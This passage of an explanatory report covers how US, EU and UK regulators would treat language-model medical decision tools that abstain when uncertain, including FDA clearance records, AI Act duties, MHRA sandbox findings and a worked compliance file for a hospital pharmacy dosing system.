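**Performance evidence** goes into the marketing submission. A 510(k) submission has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, and the highest-risk class generally needs premarket approval. The required evidence depends on the device and its risks. UpDoc's submission included software, cybersecurity and usability testing but no clinical testing. Its predicate was another insulin dose calculator. It would be harder to show that a system that writes free-text drug advice is equivalent to such a calculator, and the manufacturer would probably need evidence on the answers themselves. Local test sets and silent trials can provide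 some of that evidence.

Labelling must describe the device truthfully. A claim that the system "declines when it is unsure" could mislead users if they assume the remaining answers are safe. A more informative label would include the error rate among answered cases, the types of question tested and a warning that errors the model makes consistently can pass the abstention threshold.

**Predetermined change control plans**, covered by section 515C, let a manufacturer make specified changes to a device without a new submission each time. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device. If a change goes outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs a new submission. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects these plans to define how much a model's parameters may change, how the manufacturer will notify users, and how it will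 monitor performance for drift.

For an abstaining system, a plan might allow the entropy threshold to move between 0.2 and 0.6 after a model update, provided that a fresh test puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate among answered cases below 2%. With 300 answered cases, the new version could pass with one error, but two would raise the bound to 2.1% and block the release. The plan would be of little use if a supplier replaced the model without notice, so the manufacturer also needs a contract that fixes the version and requires warning of changes.

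### What the FDA cleared in K253281

Published accounts conflict over whether any cleared device uses generative AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first software device with patient-facing language models. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, and cites a government spokesperson who said the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI.

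The FDA's records confirm the clearance but don't mention a language model. The entry for K253281 in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025 with a change plan. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat through a component called the UpDoc Agent, and the software calculates insulin instructions from a clinician's treatment plan. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires any change under the change plan to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same inputs must give the same dose.

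The FDA cleared UpDoc, but its public records don't show that it authorised a language model to generate medical advice. Innolitics interprets the records similarly in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, describing the device as a conversational interface around fixed dosing rules. If the conversation runs on a language model, as the company says, the device would seem to fit the FDA's definition of generative AI, which includes models that generate text and audio, as quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The spokesperson's statement would then be true only if the FDA doesn't count a device whose language model only collects data, and the records don't show whether that is the case.

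UpDoc is weak support for clearing a system that writes its own drug advice, but it is a better example of a handoff inside a regulated device. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A fixed rule triggers the lock, without a disagreement score. The app is still a device even though it sometimes refuses to give a dose.

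### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is much more relevant to language models that abstain. It sets no requirements. The FDA states on the paper's page that it is not draft or final guidance and doesn't communicate what evidence the agency expects in submissions. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt the ideas in it.

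Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes the FDA's discussion paper in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics had lobbied for one of the discussion paper's main ideas.

The paper would rate each function's risk on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving general information, through directing someone towards an action, to acting under supervision or alone. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice doesn't make it less directive. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high.

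Abstention probably wouldn't change a system's position much on either axis. It can make wrong answers less common, but the consequence axis measures the harm from relying on wrong answers, not how often they occur. Displaying an overdose is just as dangerous whether the system answers 40% of questions or all of them. The benefit of abstention would have to be demonstrated in the test results.

Those tests would start with benchmarks of the finished product, chosen from ten elements. Several bear directly on abstention:

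| Benchmark element | What the FDA would want to test | Difficulty for a disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence, including on contested or outdated information | The model can give the same outdated advice in every sample |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Results across repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations | A repeatable answer can still be wrong |
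| Recognition of safety-critical situations | Escalating too rarely or too often | Low disagreement doesn't mean that a case is safe |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing too much | A very strict threshold could count as over-refusal |
| Quantitative analysis | Dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values | All samples can use the same wrong weight |

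The calibration and reproducibility elements could conflict. A temperature near zero would make repeated runs match, but it would also make the disagreement score useless. One solution is to measure how repeatable the final decision is instead. If the system receives the same question 20 times, it should nearly always make the same choice between answering and declining, even if the ten samples behind each choice vary.

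Benchmarks would come before clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. Not every device would need a prospective study.

| Form of confirmation | How it works | What it could show about abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The system processes inputs from past patients | Coverage and the error rate among answered cases |
| Shadow deployment | It processes live cases while its outputs stay hidden | Missing data and the number of handoffs in real use |
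| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors talk to it | Whether it asks for missing facts or escalates |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians assess its performance on real cases | The severity of errors and whether withheld answers were right |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow its use in care, sometimes in a randomised trial | What clinicians do after an answer or an abstention |

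Where there is no single correct output, the software's output could be compared with that of a panel of clinicians or the median clinician in practice. A language model could help grade the results, but the FDA's principle that graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer would apply to it too. That would rule out the method used in the women's health and radiology studies, where the model that answered the questions also judged which answers matched.

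### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The discussion paper also says the FDA could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. According to Innolitics, monitoring options include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift.

Innolitics supports this trade, arguing that a premarket study tests one version on one population, months before release, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says the shift would save companies money. The argument is strongest for systems whose underlying model changes often, because the original study soon describes an old version.

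But monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. In the earlier audit example, a slow audit took a month to detect a doubling of the error rate. A manufacturer that wants to rely on monitoring should therefore have to commit to an audit size, an alarm level and a way to switch the system off. There seems to be little reason to let monitoring replace a premarket test that could have found potentially fatal errors.

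The FDA is running a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts selected digital health products from premarket authorisation requirements while their makers collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### Responses to the discussion paper

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, in *GenAI*, counted more than 500, with widely differing advice.

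The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two risk axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to create a new classification system that automatically determines the route to market. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers and reviewers could otherwise place similar devices differently. It also objects to testing a model's general "competency" and would rather test specific tasks, including whether the system recognises when to escalate. Testing specific tasks seems better for an abstaining system, because GPT-4.1's results differ enough between specialties that a general score is a poor guide to performance in a particular use.

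Groups representing health care providers are more concerned about responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their products. Handing a draft to a clinician for review therefore shouldn't excuse the developer from measuring how often reviewers miss the software's errors. The American Medical Association (AMA) has also called for risk-based oversight.

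Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. That disagreement may delay any move from discussion paper to guidance. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many companies are meanwhile concentrating on generative AI products that don't trigger the device rules, such as administrative tools.

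## European Union and United Kingdom requirements

EU law has no exclusion for software whose recommendations a clinician can independently review, so a pharmacy system that falls outside the US device rules can still be a medical device in the EU. Its supplier may therefore need a certificate to sell it there.

### When decision support is a device in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a group of member states' representatives, treats such software as a device if it does more than store, transmit or simply search data, and does so for the benefit of individual patients.

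The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. In 2017, under the earlier device rules, the court ruled on software similar to the pharmacy system. It held that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it never acts on the patient's body.

Software that finds the apixaban page in a drug reference isn't a medical device, but software that takes a patient's weight and kidney function and returns a dose is. Software that answers a question about no particular patient, such as what sotorasib targets, is probably closer to the drug reference search. According to the consultancy OpenRegulatory, in *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), device status depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims the software does, not on how it works. As in the US, adding an abstention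 threshold therefore won't exempt a dosing tool from the rules.

A hospital that builds the system for its own patients is exempt from certification under Article 5(5) of the MDR if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. The hospital still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements.

### How Rule 11 sets the risk class

Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I.

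Many dosing errors could kill someone, so a literal reading would put a lot of dosing tools in class III. The MDCG guidance softens this with an indicative table:

| Patient's situation | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives the decision | Information only informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

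Answers about routine doses for stable inpatients would probably fall in class IIa, or in IIb if the answer effectively sets the dose. As with the FDA's proposed risk ratings, abstention doesn't lower the class, because the rule depends on how much harm a decision could do. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must review the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale.

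### What the clinical evaluation has to show

MDCG guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. For an abstaining system, the evaluation should cover both answers and abstentions.

A **valid clinical association** means that well-founded evidence shows the output corresponds to the patient's condition or the right treatment. For a dose, that evidence can come from the drug's approved label. For an abstention, the manufacturer should show that the model is more likely to be wrong on this kind of question when the disagreement score is high. Published studies support that link, except when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

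**Technical performance** means that the software reliably produces the intended output from its inputs. For this system, that includes the equivalence judge's error rates and whether the system declines when the score crosses the threshold. The MDR also requires repeatability, which is harder to show for a method that relies on random sampling. As with the FDA's reproducibility benchmark, the manufacturer can test whether the final decision is repeatable instead of testing the ten samples used to reach it.

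**Clinical performance** means that the output is clinically relevant for the intended users and patients. The evaluation should therefore include what clinicians decide when the model abstains, since deferrals led to more missed treatments in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, so a class IIa pharmacy system qualifies and a class I system generally doesn't. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this classification settled since the EU's political agreement of May 2026 (*Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*).

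| Duty | What the Act requires | For a system that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the product's life, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Treat consistent errors and misread abstentions as separate hazards |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Perform consistently, withstand faults, and state accuracy in the instructions | State coverage beside accuracy, and withhold the answer if the equivalence judge fails |
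| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | Oversight has to include displayed answers, which never reach the handoff queue |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Log each abstention and the versions behind it |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | Audit displayed answers as well as declined cases |

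The hospital must also follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. The Act does not require disagreement scores or abstention.

### Which dates apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. These are the dates that matter for a language model in a medical device:

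| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Suppliers and hospitals have to support their staff's AI literacy; the 2026 amendment says they needn't guarantee any particular level |
| 2 August 2026 | New systems have to mark generated text in machine-readable form, unless an exception applies |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty extends to systems already on the market |
| August 2027 | The European Commission is due to publish guidance on combining device and AI duties, and rules that limit duplicate requirements |
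| 2 September 2027 | Guidance on monitoring plans is due, with a voluntary template |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties start for medical devices |

The monitoring duty is in a different chapter of the Act, whose general start date was August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies devices as high-risk starts in 2028, so for devices the duty should effectively start then.

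A system placed on the market before August 2028 does not have to meet the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model would probably count as such a change, so a product built on a frequently updated commercial model may not stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

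The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply, and it could include the terms on model versions and updates recommended earlier.

A separate European Commission proposal, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most high-risk duties don't apply directly. Requirements on AI would come through the device rules instead. The proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes. The 2026 amendment made this move for machinery but not for medical devices. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry body MedTech Europe called that "not the outcome" it had sought.

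In June 2026, the member states still had no common position on the proposal, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. A manufacturer should plan for August 2028 unless the proposal becomes law.

### Device rules in Great Britain

Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Software that allows direct diagnosis is usually in class IIa there, while much other decision support is in class I. The manufacturer of a class I device declares its own compliance and registers the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The same pharmacy system could therefore need outside review in France but not in England.

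It is hard to decide when text counts as "direct diagnosis". The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) compares telling users that they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia with reporting a low haemoglobin value. The first looks more like a diagnosis, but either could lead someone to take the same action.

Rules on post-market surveillance became stricter in June 2025. Manufacturers of devices in every class need a surveillance plan and must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health. An incident that might have led to serious harm can count, so if a system displays a tenfold overdose, the error may be reportable even if a nurse catches it. The MHRA acknowledges that the rules are based on discrete, detectable changes in performance, whereas an AI system's performance can drift without any obvious incident.

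Draft UK regulations would let an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, authorise planned changes in advance, much like the US change control plans. Class I products couldn't use the UK process. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* gives December 2026 as the expected adoption date and June 2027 as the start date. The government has also consulted on accepting the EU's CE mark indefinitely, according to *Implementation of the future regulations*.

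### NHS clinical safety standards

Two further standards apply to health software in the NHS in England, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the supplier and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses the product. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management.

The two safety cases need different evidence. The supplier can show how often displayed answers are wrong, but only the hospital knows whether anyone staffs the handoff queue at night. A threshold that is safe with a ten-minute wait may not be safe with a six-hour wait, so the hospital can't adopt the supplier's hazard log unchanged.

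### What the AI Airlock found about language models

The AI Airlock is an MHRA programme that tests how the device rules work on real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, so the figures are not the regulator's measurements.

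The product TORTUS uses a language model to write clinical notes from conversations. About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose without active safeguards, compared with 20% with them. One safeguard, a filter against manipulated prompts, worked in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the system. An abstention threshold tuned on artificially difficult questions could similarly work in tests but make little difference in real use.

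TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use. Workshop participants worried that such reliability would lead users to check less carefully over time. The MHRA concludes that human oversight can weaken during a product's life and suggests using review time and the extent of edits as indirect signs of this.

Another test involved an NHS England tool that summarises hospital stays. The tool's draft change plan blocks a new prompt or model if measures such as the hallucination rate fall outside preset limits. The MHRA found that using a language model to grade outputs isn't enough assurance by itself, which suggests that automated grading alone isn't enough to validate abstention.

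A cancer test from the same phase introduced the test replacement rate, a measure close to coverage. It is the share of cases in which the software gives a definite result, so the laboratory can skip a further test. It isn't a standard performance measure, but the MHRA considers it relevant to a product's practical value.

The programme has since received three more years of funding. A new strand for AI in mental health opened to applicants on 23 November 2026, according to *AI Airlock*.

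### The national commission's proposals

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026), compares the Commission's main proposal to learner plates on a car. New AI models would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation by performing safely in real use. Monitoring would continue as long as the product is in use, and the public could search for safety information about it.

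This approach would suit an abstaining language model. A supplier could begin with a clinician approving every answer, then release only the answers with low disagreement, and loosen the threshold as audit results accumulate. But supervised use can't show how people behave when nobody checks the answers, so each stage would need its own evidence.

The commission also wants more scrutiny of products that manufacturers self-classify as class I, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It recommends contracts that divide the safety work between supplier and hospital, so that front-line staff are not left with all of it. These recommendations are not law, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a cross-government response will follow.

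### A worked file for one product

Suppose a supplier wants to sell the pharmacy system in the EU and England as a class IIa device under the MDR. The system answers non-urgent questions about doses and interactions for adult inpatients. The figures below are invented.

The claim could read: "The system shows an answer only when at least nine of ten sampled answers agree in meaning. In testing, it answered 75% of questions, and 1.25% of those answers were wrong. Agreement does not guarantee that an answer is correct." The shorter claim "answers only when certain" would be risky because the MDR prohibits misleading statements about safety and performance.

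In a silent trial, the model answered 60 of 1,600 questions incorrectly. The system displayed 1,200 answers, 15 of them wrong, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 1.9%. It withheld the other 400, of which 45 were wrong and 355 right. Pharmacists independently answered all 1,600 questions and made 40 errors, 12 of them on the withheld questions. If users accept every displayed answer and pharmacists handle the rest equally well, the total is 27 errors. That is fewer than the pharmacists' 40, but the difference could be due to chance, so the supplier shouldn't claim that the system improves on them. The supplier also needs a supervised trial of what pharmacists do after an abstention.

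Of the 15 wrong answers displayed, 13 were unanimous, so a stricter threshold would have stopped only two. None of the 15 could have caused severe harm, but with 1,200 answers the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is still 0.25%. At 300 displayed answers a day, that would allow up to about five severe errors a week. The supplier therefore adds checks that compare each weight with the patient's records and each dose with the approved label. Under the MDR, a supplier can't rely on a warning where it could practicably build a safeguard into the design.

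| Place in the documentation | Content for this product | Required by law | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device description (MDR Annex II, section 1) | Users, patients and excluded questions | Intended purpose and how the device works | Examples of questions outside its scope |
| Instructions for use (section 2) | The claim and a warning about consistent errors | Residual risks; accuracy figures from August 2028 | Coverage and errors by type of question |
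| Design information (section 3) | Model version, prompt, sampling settings, judge and threshold | Enough detail to understand the design | A dated model version fixed by contract |
| Risk management (section 5) | Consistent errors, delayed handoffs and misread abstentions | Hazards, controls and remaining risks | A second model to check unanimous answers |
| Verification and validation (section 6) | Audit of the judge and the 1,600-question test | Software testing | Marking by clinicians who can't see the scores |
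| Clinical evaluation report (section 6) | The three parts, for answers and abstentions | The report and sufficient clinical evidence | A combined error rate that includes handoffs |
| Surveillance plan (MDR Annex III) | Audit of 30 displayed answers a day | A plan and serious incident reports | A set sample size and alarm level |
| Logging specification (AI Act documentation) | Scores, decisions and versions | Automatic event logs from August 2028 | All ten answers and their clusters |
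| NHS safety cases, kept separately | Supplier's and hospital's hazard logs | DCB0129 and DCB0160, in England | Joint review before each update |

The AI Act allows a single set of technical documentation for both EU laws, and most of the evidence can also support the British file. The supplier would need about three weeks to detect a doubling of the error rate if it audits 30 answers a day. If it later loosens the threshold to eight matching answers out of ten, it has to test the new setting and revise the claim, the risk assessment and the clinical evaluation. It should also ask the notified body whether the change needs approval before release.
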